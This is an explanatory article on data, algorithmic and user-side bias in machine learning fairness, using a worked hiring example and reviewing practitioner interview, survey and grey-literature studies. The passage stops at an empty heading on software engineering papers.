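# Data bias, algorithmic bias and user-side bias in machine learning fairness work

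## Three sources of bias and how they feed one another

Bias in machine learning is a systematic skew in the data, design or results of a system that makes predictions from examples. Fairness research focuses on skews that leave one group of people worse off than another. For example, a recruiting tool may rate women's applications below men's, or a face-analysis program may fail more often on people with dark skin. Employers, banks, hospitals and courts use such systems, so people can lose out on jobs or loans, or be jailed while they await trial, because of these skews.

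An unfair result can come from the data, the system's design or its users. The data may be faulty, or it may accurately record an unjust past. The builders' choices about what the system should optimise and how to test it can add a skew that the data did not contain. Users then react to the system's output, and their reactions become data for the next version. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) arranges these sources in a loop, with arrows from data to algorithm, from algorithm to user, and from user back to data.

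In everyday talk, people describe the problem more narrowly. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe a "common refrain" that machine learning systems behave badly when "data is biased". How much of the loop that phrase covers depends on what the speaker counts as data, and researchers differ on this.

### From records to predictions

An employer that wants software to sort job applications might start with records of past applicants. Each record holds *features*, the facts the software may use, such as a degree, years of experience or the words in a CV. It also holds a *label*, the answer the software should learn to give, here "hired" or "rejected". These records are the *training data*.

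Training is a search. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, set it out in two steps. The builder picks a family of possible functions from features to labels, and a loss, which is a number for how far a function's answers fall from the recorded ones. The most common loss adds up the squared gaps over all N records:

L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ stands for the features of applicant i and yᵢ for the label. The computer then searches the family for the function with the smallest loss, and that function is the *model*. Given the features of a new applicant, the model produces a *prediction*, usually a score that the employer turns into a yes or no by setting a threshold. Builders keep some records out of training to test the model on new people. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, 600 of 1,000 records are used for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model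 and 300 for the final test.

The label in this example is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for something else. The employer wants to find people who can do the job, but the records show only whom managers hired. Features can act as proxies too. An employer may delete sex or race from the records and still get a model that sorts applicants by it, because other features carry the same information. Hellström and colleagues mention area code and hairstyle as stand-ins for race.

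### Error and unfairness

Statisticians use "bias" to mean a regular pattern of error, like that of a scale that always reads two kilos heavy. This differs from unfairness to a group. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) distinguishes error biases, where a model departs from the facts it should represent, from inequality biases, where it treats members of different groups differently. The paper also describes process biases, which are departures from some ideal way of reasoning. Error and inequality biases can each occur without the other. A model that scores every applicant ten points too high is in error but treats men and women alike. A model that perfectly predicts whom managers will hire makes no error, but its predictions will favour men if the managers do.

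Unequal treatment is not always unfair. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in an early version of their framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of medicine, where a patient's sex can matter for interpreting symptoms and a model that ignored it would serve patients worse.

Bias in one sense is also indispensable. Infinitely many functions fit any set of records exactly, and most of them only memorise those records. To make useful predictions about a new applicant, the builder has to prefer some functions over others, for example straight lines over wild curves. Computer scientists have called this preference *inductive bias* since around 1980. The overlap in vocabulary causes trouble, because a promise to "reduce bias" can mean quite different things in different papers. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence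 research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) ran a topic analysis on 6,520 articles and found that some researchers treat bias as a parameter to tune and others as a social harm.

### Measuring a difference between groups

Suppose the employer's records cover 100 past applicants, half of them women.

| | Applied | Hired | Rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.6 |
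| Women | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 |

The simplest measure, the *selection-rate difference*, subtracts men's selection rate from women's. Here it is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so women's chance of getting a job was 40 percentage points lower than men's. A difference of zero is called demographic or statistical parity. The *selection-rate ratio* divides women's rate by men's. Here it is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, so women got jobs at a third of the rate of men.

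Auditors usually compare such a figure with a fixed threshold. A common one is the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. With the men's rate at 0.6, the employer would have had to hire 24 of the 50 women to reach that ratio. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to judging by a single number because it varies widely when the group is small. One extra hire among the 50 women raises their rate by 0.02, but if only five of them are aged over 50, one extra hire among those five raises the smaller group's rate by 0.2. Fixed thresholds thus raise false alarms for small groups and can miss real gaps in large ones, so Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

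Selection rates leave out whether the applicants were suitable. *Equal opportunity* brings that in:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1)

Ŷ = 1 means that the model recommends the applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant is actually suitable, and A is the applicant's sex. In words, suitable women and suitable men should have the same chance of being recommended. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires that unsuitable women and unsuitable men have the same chance of being recommended.

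The test result depends on what Y means. A model that reproduces the old decisions exactly would recommend the 30 men and 10 women whom the managers hired. If the tester takes Y to mean "hired", the model recommends every man and every woman with that label, so both sides of the equation equal 1 and the model passes. Now suppose that 30 of the men and 30 of the women had been suitable, and that the managers hired all of those men but only 10 of those women. Measured against suitability, the same predictions score 1 for men and 0.33 for women. A tester who has only the managers' decisions cannot tell these two situations apart. The selection-rate difference is −0.4 in both, which shows the gap but not its cause.

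### The loop and its types

Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate their loop with a web search engine. Users click mostly on the top results, and the engine records those clicks and uses them as a sign of what people want when it ranks later results. Results near the top therefore grow more popular because of their position, whatever their quality. The published survey sorts 19 types of bias onto the loop's three arrows, with seven on the arrow from data to algorithm, five on the arrow from algorithm to user and seven on the arrow from user to data.

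**Data-to-algorithm biases** are faults in the records a model learns from. Representation bias, for example, arises when the sample leaves out part of the population. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States and only 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag report that a model trained on ImageNet did markedly worse on pictures from Pakistan or India in some categories, such as "bridegroom". Sampling bias is closely related and arises when the collector draws some subgroups more heavily than others.

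Data can also bias an algorithm through what the records measure or leave out. Measurement bias occurs when the records are a poor measure of what they are meant to capture. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, used earlier arrests, including those of friends and family, as a measure of risk. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so arrest more people there, which makes arrests a poor and uneven measure of crime. Omitted variable bias occurs when the data lack a decisive variable, as when a company predicts which customers will leave without data on a cheaper competitor that has just opened.

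Aggregation bias comes from grouping together people who differ. Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, a blood measure whose levels vary in complicated ways by sex and ethnicity, so one model for all patients may suit no group well, even when every group is equally represented. The best-known form is Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in the whole reverses in its parts. This could be true of the hiring table. Suppose 40 men and 5 women applied for engineering jobs, and the employer hired 29 of the men (73%) and 4 of the women (80%). The other 10 men and 45 women applied for clerical jobs, and the employer hired 1 man (10%) and 6 women (13%). Women were hired at a higher rate for both kinds of job, yet the employer still hired 30 men and 10 women overall. Something similar happened in graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.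 The remaining types on the arrow involve related mistakes, either mixing people who joined a website in different years when studying change over time or reading too much into who is linked to whom in a social network.

**Algorithm to user.** The model, or the interface that presents its output, can also introduce bias. The survey strictly defines algorithmic bias as bias that is absent from the input data and added only by the algorithm, for example through the choice of what to optimise or the decision to fit one model to everybody. Elsewhere, the survey describes an advertisement for science and technology jobs that was meant to be gender-neutral. A delivery system that minimised cost showed it to more men because young women are a sought-after audience and cost more to reach.

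User interaction bias covers the effects of the interface. People can click only on what they see (presentation bias), and they click more on what is listed first (ranking bias). Popularity bias gives more exposure to items that are already popular, even if fake reviews made them so. Emergent bias appears some time after a system is designed, when its users or their values change. Evaluation bias comes from testing on unsuitable data. Light-skinned faces made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, two standard datasets for testing face analysis, so a program could score well on them and still fail on dark-skinned women.

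**User to data.** People produce most of the data, so it reflects them and their society. The main type of bias that results is historical bias, which is present even when the collector samples and measures perfectly. In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned almost only men was accurate. Google nonetheless changed its results to show more women. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon built a tool that rated the CVs of applicants for technical jobs from one to five, and trained it on ten years of the company's own hiring data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this tool as the prime example of historical bias because the data was accurate.

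Population bias arises when the users of a platform differ from the people a study is about. For example, women are more likely to use Pinterest, and men are more likely to post on Reddit. Self-selection bias arises when people decide for themselves whether to take part, as when a candidate's most enthusiastic supporters answer a poll. Social bias is the influence of other people's opinions. For example, a customer who means to give a low rating may raise it after seeing many high ones. The other biases on this arrow are differences in how people act on different platforms, how they write, and how both change over time.

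### Where the filing surprises

The loop sorts types of bias by the step at which they arise. It places a century of male hiring and a dataset drawn from a mostly male website under user to data, because both arise when people generate records, though most people would call them data problems. Very similar faults therefore end up on different arrows. A builder could produce datasets that look the same by picking posts unevenly from a balanced forum, which is representation bias under data to algorithm, or by picking posts evenly from a forum where women seldom write, which is population bias under user to data.

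Some of the biases grouped under "algorithm to user" also fit poorly there. Algorithmic bias begins with the people who build the system, before any user is involved. Evaluation bias often comes from a dataset that includes the wrong people, and it is placed in this group because the dataset is used to test the model, not to train it.

The number of types that count as "data bias" depends on how broadly the term is read. The narrow reading covers only the data-to-algorithm arrow, which has seven of the 19 types. Adding the user-to-data arrow makes 14, and counting faulty test sets makes 15. The number of types on an arrow doesn't indicate how much harm comes from them. The survey's early draft also leaned towards the broad reading. In the September 2019 preprint, Mehrabi and colleagues put 23 types in a single list under the heading "Bias in Data", including algorithmic bias, even though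 they defined it as bias that is not present in the data. Only a diagram assigned the types to arrows. The later version changed the heading to cover data, algorithms and user experiences, sorted the text by arrow, dropped three types that concern the conduct of researchers and analysts, and made Simpson's paradox a part of aggregation bias.

Mehrabi and colleagues put each type of bias on the arrow "where we thought they were most effective". They warn twice that the definitions are intertwined and that anyone who tackles one type should consider how it affects the others.

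### Once round the loop

The hiring example shows how one type of bias can lead to another. If the managers preferred men, the labels in the 100 records already contain historical bias. The employer deletes the column for sex and trains a model to match the old decisions as often as possible. Sex would have helped the model do this, since a rule that accepted every man and rejected every woman would agree with the managers in 70 of the 100 cases. Features that correlate with sex help for the same reason, so training will tend to give them weight. The model then does well when the builder tests it on held-out records from the same managers.

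A year later, another 50 men and 50 women apply, equally suited to the work. Suppose the model repeats the old rates and recommends 30 men and 10 women. The software lists these 40 people by score, 20 to a screen, and the first screen shows 17 men and 3 women. A busy recruiter fills all 20 vacancies from that screen. The selection rates are now 0.34 for men and 0.06 for women, and the ratio has fallen from 0.33 to 0.18. The difference has shrunk from −0.4 to −0.28 because the employer hired fewer people, so an auditor who tracked only the difference would report progress even though the ratio got worse.

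The new decisions are then added to the old records, and the next model trains on both. Over the two years, the records contain 47 hires among 100 men and 13 among 100 women, so the hiring rate for women is 0.28 times the rate for men. Attitudes to women haven't changed since the first year. The extra skew came from the layout of a list and a recruiter short of time, but it will look like a fault in the data to whoever builds the next model.

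*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) names the ways a decision can affect the system that made it, drawing on 24 papers about such loops in lending, policing, recommendation and other fields. The files in the example form an ML model feedback loop, since the decision shapes the data for retraining. A sampling feedback loop would open if women heard about their chances and stopped applying. A decision can also change the person (a hire gains skills), the person's recorded features (a hire gains a line on the CV) or the outcome the system is trying to predict. For example, a borrower whom the model rates as risky may get a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

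If the employer switched to a better label, such as job performance, it would have that label only for the people it hired. Of the first 100 applicants, 30 men and 10 women would have a label, so women would drop from half of the applicants to a quarter of the usable records. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash et al., 2018) describes the same gap in courts, which never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

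Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias. In the example, a recruiter who read both screens and hired the same share of the listed men as of the listed women would have kept the ratio at 0.33. A recruiter who interviewed equal numbers of men and women might have raised it.

### Other ways to divide the subject

Jarrahi and colleagues find the division into data, model and use across the existing reviews. An earlier version dates from 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted the biases of computer systems into preexisting ones, which come from society, technical ones, which come from the design, and emergent ones, which appear in use. Mehrabi and colleagues adopted the category of emergent bias from them and kept its name. They took the strict definition of algorithmic bias, along with the effects of presentation and ranking,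 from a 2018 article by Baeza-Yates on bias on the Web. That origin in Web research may explain why the middle of their loop fits search engines and recommendations much better than courts or hospitals, where a professional reads one score at a time.

Many of the other types come from Suresh and Guttag's 2019 framework, which follows a system's life cycle from data collection to use. They first listed six sources of harm and added a seventh, learning bias, in 2021. Their framework matches the loop on most faults and differs on a few.

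| Fault in the hiring example | Arrow, for Mehrabi and colleagues | Stage, for Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|
| Managers preferred men | User to data (historical bias) | The world before collection (historical bias) |
| The records hold few women | Data to algorithm (representation bias) | Sampling (representation bias) |
| Managers' ratings stand in for ability | Data to algorithm (measurement bias) | Choice of features and labels (measurement bias) |
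| One model serves very different jobs | Data to algorithm (aggregation bias) | Building the model (aggregation bias) |
| The training objective widens a gap | Algorithm to user (algorithmic bias) | Training (learning bias) |
| The test records hold few women | Algorithm to user (evaluation bias) | Testing (evaluation bias) |
| Recruiters treat a score as a verdict | No type of its own | Use (deployment bias) |

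The two schemes differ most clearly on aggregation bias. The loop of data, algorithm and user bias classifies it as a fault in the data. Suresh and Guttag treat it as a limit of the function the builder chose to fit, one that a more flexible model could overcome with the same records. Their scheme also accounts better for human decision-makers, since deployment bias covers a judge or recruiter who uses a score for something it was not built for. The loop shows more clearly how one round leads to the next, although Suresh and Guttag's life-cycle diagram also includes feedback.

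Mitchell and colleagues instead divide "biased data" into statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by poor sampling or measurement. Societal bias occurs when the data accurately record a world that people find objectionable. More careful data collection can correct statistical bias, but societal bias may have no technical fix.

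Whether the hiring table shows societal bias or measurement error depends on what it is taken to record. As a record of whom the managers hired, the table is accurate, and its skew is societal. But its labels may be badly wrong about who could do the job, which would be measurement error. Hellström and colleagues also consider how the labels were produced. They would call any prejudice in them annotator bias, a fault of data generation, if the employer had paid people to read old applications and mark them "approve" or "reject". When the labels are real past decisions, they count the prejudice as the bias of the world.

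The category a builder assigns to a bias affects what they do next, which Suresh and Guttag illustrate with a story of two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, so she collects more records of women who had them and retrains the model, which improves it. A co-worker whose model rates female job applicants too low tries the same remedy. It doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by people and the new records carry the same kind of rating. The same thing happens in the hiring table. If the employer adds another 50 women judged by the same managers in the same way, it has records of 100 women, of whom it hired 20, and the selection rate is still 0.2.

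## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Practitioners, the people who build, test and maintain products that use machine learning, mostly name the data when researchers ask them where a team should intervene to make a product fairer. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of the subject in industry. It combined interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies with a later anonymous survey that 267 people answered.

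The interviewees worked on products such as image captioning, speech recognition, translation, web search, chatbots and tutoring software. The researchers began with six short interviews with product managers to ask whether fairness came up in their team's work at all. In the other 29 interviews, they went through each stage of development, starting with data collection, and asked what problems the team had met, then what the interviewee would have asked an all-knowing oracle at that moment. They based the survey's answer options on themes from the interviews, so the survey mainly measures how common those themes were, although respondents could add their own answers.

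### The 2019 baseline

Most of the practitioners Holstein and colleagues interviewed said their teams saw data collection, rather than model development, as the most important place to intervene. Holstein and colleagues give no count, and write "most" in their introduction but "many" in their results. By contrast, academic researchers at the time mostly treated the dataset as fixed and looked for algorithms that would correct its faults.

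The survey results are broadly consistent with the interviews. About 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over data collection, and 58% of those said they considered fairness at that stage. Only 21% of the 267 respondents (about 56 people) worked on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem in a product. Of these, 73% (about 41 people) had collected more training data, the most common remedy.

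An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring said that the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students to score this group fairly. Such essays were rare in the records, and the team did not know how to find more without paying people to score everything. This is representation bias, which Mehrabi and colleagues place on the arrow from data to algorithm in their loop.

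Gathering the missing records could also be hard when a team didn't know enough to check them. Customers of one image-captioning product complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. A developer on the team said that adding pictures sounded easy, but nobody there knew what all these people looked like. The developer could check a picture of Beyoncé but not one of a star from Taiwan. Teams also guessed how much extra data a group needed, and 66% of respondents said that help in estimating this would be very or extremely useful.

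### Repairs away from the data

Not all practitioners started with data collection. A developer on one image-captioning team called it a "last resort" because of its cost, while a product manager on another captioning team called it the default place to start.

The manager's own team did not always follow that default. Its program often captioned pictures of female doctors as "nurse". The team traced the error to an imbalance in the training data, which is on the data-to-algorithm arrow, but fixed it on the algorithm-to-user arrow by replacing both "nurse" and "doctor" with "healthcare professional" in the output. Counting the remedies teams use is therefore a poor way to judge what caused their problems. This also applies to the 73%, since a team may collect data to make up for a fault in the model.

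Changing the captions was a simple example of *fail-soft* design, which accepts that a model will make mistakes and limits the harm of the worst ones. About 40% of respondents said they had tried such strategies. Holstein and colleagues asked about fixes only when a respondent's team had already found problems, so the 40% is probably a share of that subgroup and not of all 267 respondents, though the paper does not make this clear.

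Interviewees whose products involved long exchanges with users wanted to audit the whole system. A manager who worked on adaptive learning software compared it to a medical treatment, which doctors expect to affect some groups of patients differently. On this view, a team should measure how the product affects different groups of students, not just check each model on its own. Someone who worked on chatbots wanted to simulate many conversations and look for risky patterns. A web search team had experimented with the image results for "CEO", which were mostly white and male, and learned from user studies that many people thought it unethical for the company to "manipulate" the results.

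These concerns belong to the algorithm-to-user arrow, and interviewees raised them readily when their product held conversations or ranked items. They also raised some concerns that belong to the user-to-data arrow. A speech recognition manager wanted ways to encourage some groups to use the product more, because its users' speech became its training data. The essay-scoring team suspected that irrelevant features of an essay swayed the people who scored it. Of the respondents asked about this, 69% said tools to reduce human bias in labelling or scoring would be very or extremely useful.

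Practitioners said much less about how people's responses to a system become its next training data. The clearest mention came from a data scientist who worked on mentoring software. Because the product adapted to its users over a long period, the data scientist wanted to run it on simulated mentees first to see whether some kinds of personalisation would widen gaps between them.

Although practitioners preferred to work on the data, teams often struggled to isolate the cause of an unfair result, and several had spent time and money on efforts that failed. Some 63% of respondents said that a tool to help them choose between working on the training data and working on the model would be very or extremely useful, which suggests that many were not confident the data was at fault.

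### Interviews since 2024

In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists, about projects in 23 countries. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average. Holstein and colleagues had sought out teams whose products had been in the news for unfair behaviour, but this study left the word "fairness" out of its invitations. Some participants were barely familiar with the idea of fairness, and one said it was the first time he had heard of it. Interviewers gave people who were stuck a definition and an example in which an AI system favours the wealthy.

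Data was still the most common answer to every question about sources or remedies. The table shows how many of the 26 people gave each kind of answer. A person could give more than one, or none.

| Question | Data | Model | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does fairness mean? | 12 | 10 | Ethics and accountability: 4 |
| What makes fairness hard to identify and apply? | 12 | 3 | Unclear definitions and metrics: 4; time: 1 |
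| What makes fairness hard to check? | 10 | 4 | Context and organisation: 4; evaluation methods: 3; unclear definitions: 2 |
| What do you do to promote it? | 7 | 2 | Ethical and social discussion: 1; no technique: 11 |

When the interviewers asked participants for an example from their own work, 13 described a problem with the data. An engineer in Ecuador, for instance, had used an American dataset and found that the model kept making mistakes on Black people there. Four described how attributes such as gender affected a model. One of these four had removed gender and city from the features and judged the model fairer without them.

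Data was the leading answer, but by less than the paper's wording implies. Boufaied and colleagues call the 12 people who defined fairness through data a majority, though 12 of 26 is 46%. They also included answers that mentioned both data and the model in this group. One participant in the group said that a model trained on a COVID-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, which confuses fairness with accuracy and has little to do with where bias comes from. When asked how fairness concerns arise early in a project, participants mentioned only data problems: imbalance and poor labels (8 people), over- or under-represented groups (4) and missing regions (1). Projects often have no model at that stage, so the question favoured answers about data.

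Participants' actions on fairness were more modest than their statements about it. Eleven used no technique to promote it, and one participant called it "a cherry on top of the cake". When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 left it out of the decision.

Without prompting, these participants brought up the part of the loop where data affects the algorithm. They also discussed the algorithm itself, but many of the ten who defined fairness through the model described how a fair model behaves, not how a model becomes unfair. A few found the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, hard to control. In their introduction, Boufaied and colleagues list bias from user interaction among the known sources of unfairness, but none of the themes they drew from the interviews concerns how users respond to a system.

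*Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier set of interviews that looked more closely at how teams notice bias. The 22 professionals interviewed worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, prediction models for the energy sector, language models for education, and facial recognition. "Fairness debt" is an analogy with technical debt, the extra work that a quick fix in software creates later. A team incurs fairness debt when it takes a shortcut that saves effort now but makes later correction expensive and leaves society with the harm.

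These professionals described four signs of bias. Three came from the model's behaviour: its answers did not match reality, it worked better for some groups than for others, or it behaved inconsistently in tests. The fourth was evidence that the training data was skewed. One participant's team realised something was wrong when its model recognised actions only if white people performed them. The participant said the fix would be to adjust the model "but mainly seek more diverse data". So people can notice a problem in the model's output and still look for its source in the data.

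Other remedies included retraining and auditing the model, plans for handling a crisis after release, more diverse teams and ethical review. The crisis plans involved keeping users informed, which treats them as people to reassure rather than as a source of bias. De Souza Santos and colleagues do not report how many people mentioned each point, but they compared the answers with eight root causes of bias from earlier work. Participants readily recognised training and testing biases, but less often mentioned historical bias or bias in a system's requirements (the description of what it should do).

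A team that thought of data problems only as missing groups would overlook historical bias, which belongs to the user-to-data arrow. In the hiring example, adding more records of women from the same managers did not help.

In *Navigating Fairness*, Pant and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners in eight countries. Boufaied and colleagues cite it among the studies that link unfairness to poor data, such as imbalanced datasets and too few records of minorities, and among those in which teams gave fairness lower priority than other goals. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025) review the field in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* and summarise Ryan and colleagues' interviews with 18 experts in machine learning and human-computer interaction. A lack of good data was again one of the main challenges, along with the difficulty of understanding fairness and the influence of the setting in which a system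 is used.

The agreement between these studies is some evidence for their findings, because the participants worked in different countries on different products. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent studies would be, because Ronnie de Souza Santos co-wrote both the 2024 and the 2025 interview studies, and researchers who expect a theme tend to recognise it when they group answers.

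### Ratings of every stage

The findings differ when practitioners rate a fixed list. Software engineering researchers at the University of Salerno have run two such surveys. For the first, *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Engineering*, Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They collected 197 responses in May and June 2023 and kept 117, all from people who said they had worked on machine learning projects where fairness mattered.

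Respondents rated how relevant it was to deal with fairness at each of four stages. The number who answered "very" or "extremely" was:

| Stage | Very or extremely relevant (of 117) |
|---|---|
| Data engineering (collecting and preparing data) | 83 |
| Model engineering | 82 |
| Performance and quality monitoring | 77 |
| Data analysis and dataset experimentation | 89 |

Ferrara and colleagues place the top-ranked stage after the system has gone into use, so although its name includes "data", its rank doesn't show that respondents favored collecting better training data. Data engineering and model engineering differ by one respondent. Ferrara and colleagues are also inconsistent about the order, ranking model engineering slightly below the other stages in the text but singling it out as particularly important in the summary. The safest reading is that respondents thought fairness mattered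 at every stage.

In most of the 16 fields the survey covered, however, respondents ranked fairness below qualities such as accuracy and security. Law was an exception, where they ranked fairness above accuracy.

A question with four fixed stages cannot show what respondents would raise unprompted, but their comments give some idea. Respondents recommended choosing features carefully and adding records to make a dataset more diverse, both of which concern the data-to-algorithm arrow. They also wrote about building fairness constraints into training. One pointed out that an accurate lending model may rely on records of biased lending, a clear case of historical bias and so of the user-to-data arrow. The comments that Ferrara and colleagues report mention users mainly as people whose feedback could reveal a problem, and do not discuss users whose clicks or decisions might cause one.

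In the second Salerno survey (*Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*), Voria, Sellitto and colleagues asked respondents to rate 28 practices from the research literature for impact on fairness, frequency of use and effort required. Each practice came with a short description and an example based on COMPAS, the American program for predicting reoffending. The example for data balancing was to increase the number of Black people in the dataset.

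The survey had 155 valid responses, again from Prolific. Pilot testers had found all 28 practices too much for one sitting, so the researchers split them over three questionnaires, which received 47, 52 and 56 responses. About 50 people rated each practice. For each of the three questions, an algorithm sorted the practices into three groups with similar patterns of answers. The table shows how many practices from each stage of development were in the upper groups.

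| Stage | Practices rated | Highest-impact group | Most-used group | Two highest-effort groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Data preparation | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Model building | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Training and testing | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Verification and validation | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The four most-used practices all belong to data preparation, but respondents did not rate that stage as clearly the most effective. Only two of its seven practices reached the highest-impact group, compared with two of three for requirements and two of five for verification. Voria and colleagues write in one of their summaries that data preparation had the highest perceived impact, but their own grouping of the practices does not support this.

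The gap between use and impact was clearest for data balancing, which was among the most-used practices but in the lowest of the three impact groups. Typical answers in that group were still "average" or "high". Two practices that adjust a model's outputs after training were in the highest-impact group and the same effort group as data balancing, but respondents used them less. Voria and colleagues suggest that practitioners favour methods that already fit their usual work, whether or not these do most for fairness. Ease alone would not explain the pattern, since three of the four most-used practices were in the upper effort groups.

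Two respondents argued in the comments for working on the data. One believed that work on the data before training was generally far more effective than later corrections. The other expected "fair" data to bring the biggest improvement but called it the hardest route, because a team might have to throw away much of its data and start again. Respondents had little chance to say anything about users, because the list included practices for eliciting requirements and analysing a model's outcomes, but none for changing how an interface presents those outcomes or checking how people act on them.

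The ratings are also less reliable than the neat groups suggest. At most about 5% of answers to each of the three questions were "I have no idea", and Voria and colleagues take this as a sign that respondents knew the practices. That share is surprisingly low for a list that includes adversarial learning and formal validation. Respondents had a description and a worked example on the screen and were paid for finishing, so they could give a plausible rating to a method they had never used.

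### Who answered, and about what

Nearly all these answers come from people who chose to take part, and many of them were particularly interested in fairness. Holstein and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. Many others declined to be interviewed, often because they feared giving away trade secrets or having the press learn which company they worked for. Ferrara and colleagues dropped anyone who had never worked on a project where fairness mattered, and used a Prolific filter to select people who described themselves as excited and highly motivated at work. Voria and colleagues told respondents at the start that the survey was about fairness.

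The 2025 interviews are the best check on the effect of recruiting enthusiasts, because the invitations did not mention the subject. Participants still talked mostly about data, so the emphasis on data does not depend on who was recruited that way. But enthusiasts probably make practice look better than it is. Even in Holstein and colleagues' sample, only 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none.

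The respondents were also mostly people who build the systems. Software engineers and data scientists made up about three-quarters of Voria and colleagues' sample. These studies include hardly any recruiters, judges or doctors who act on a model's scores, or people affected by those scores. Developers can inspect a dataset, but they may never see a busy recruiter stop at the first screen of candidates. About half of Holstein and colleagues' respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release. Developers may therefore leave out users' part in bias because they don't see it, so the omission is weak evidence that users contribute little.

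Practitioners' answers also depend on the questions they are asked. Malik and colleagues surveyed practitioners about diversity and inclusion under five headings: humans, data, process, system and governance. The main barriers reported were under-representation of marginalised groups, a lack of transparency in organisations and limited awareness among people early in their careers. The last two concern organisations and staff, which the other surveys barely asked about, although practitioners evidently have views on them.

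None of these studies tested whether the practitioners were right about causes. To do so, a researcher would have to change the data or the model, keep everything else the same, and measure the gap between groups before and after. Holstein and colleagues asked which remedies teams had tried, so their 73% figure covers attempts to solve a problem with more data, whether or not those attempts worked.

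## What practitioners and researchers write about

In interviews and surveys, practitioners answer questions that researchers chose. Documents that people write for their own purposes are a useful check, because the writers decide which causes of unfairness to mention. Two counts of such documents, published in December 2025, had opposite results. Writers of guides, reports and blog posts mostly blame the data, but almost twice as many software engineering papers deal with bias in the model as with bias in the data.

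### Guides, reports and blog posts

In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) examined grey literature, meaning material from outside peer-reviewed venues. In July 2025 they ran four Google searches, took the top 100 results from each and kept 65 documents with substantive discussion of fairness. They copied out 686 passages and sorted them by topic, with 231 concerning the causes of unfairness.

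| Cause | Passages | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Data and representation | 112 | 36 |
| Algorithm or model design | 48 | 26 |
| Human judgment | 28 | 15 |
| Gaps in evaluation and transparency | 8 | 6 |
| Social structure | 7 | 6 |
| Rarer causes, not listed | 28 | – |

Writers blame data for bias in 48% of the passages and model design in 21%. The gap is narrower by document, with data blamed in 36 documents, model design in 26, and both in 19. Writers who blame data discuss it in about three passages per document, compared with fewer than two for model design. Typical examples of biased data are arrest records that over-represent some communities and face datasets that contain mostly white people.

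The data category may also include some vague statements, such as one describing bias as "a long-standing risk in training AI models", which could refer to the training data or the training process. The two coders agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but for 589 of the 686 passages, the second coder reviewed the first coder's work instead of coding them from scratch.

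The same three researchers also conducted the 2025 interviews in which data was the most common answer, so the two results are not independent. Not all 65 documents came from practitioners. The searches also returned preprints, and one passage reads like a regulation, since it sets out a duty to keep system logs "for a specified period".

Of the 202 passages on remedies, 55 concern model training and bias mitigation, 31 monitoring, 30 data practices, 14 requirements and policy, and 9 fairness testing. The rest cover rarer topics. Judging by these figures, people seem to attribute bias to the data but try to fix it more often in the model.

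That reading is unreliable, because the largest category includes not only constraints on training and corrections to a model's outputs, but also resampling (drawing records from some groups more often) and reweighting (giving some records more influence on the loss). These last two are usually pre-processing methods, which act on the data before training. If just 13 of the category's 55 passages were about them, data remedies would lead by 43 to 42. Nguyen and colleagues don't give the split. According to their lists of documents, 14 of the 36 documents that blame the data recommend better data practices, and 13 recommend something from the training and mitigation category.

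### Software engineering papers

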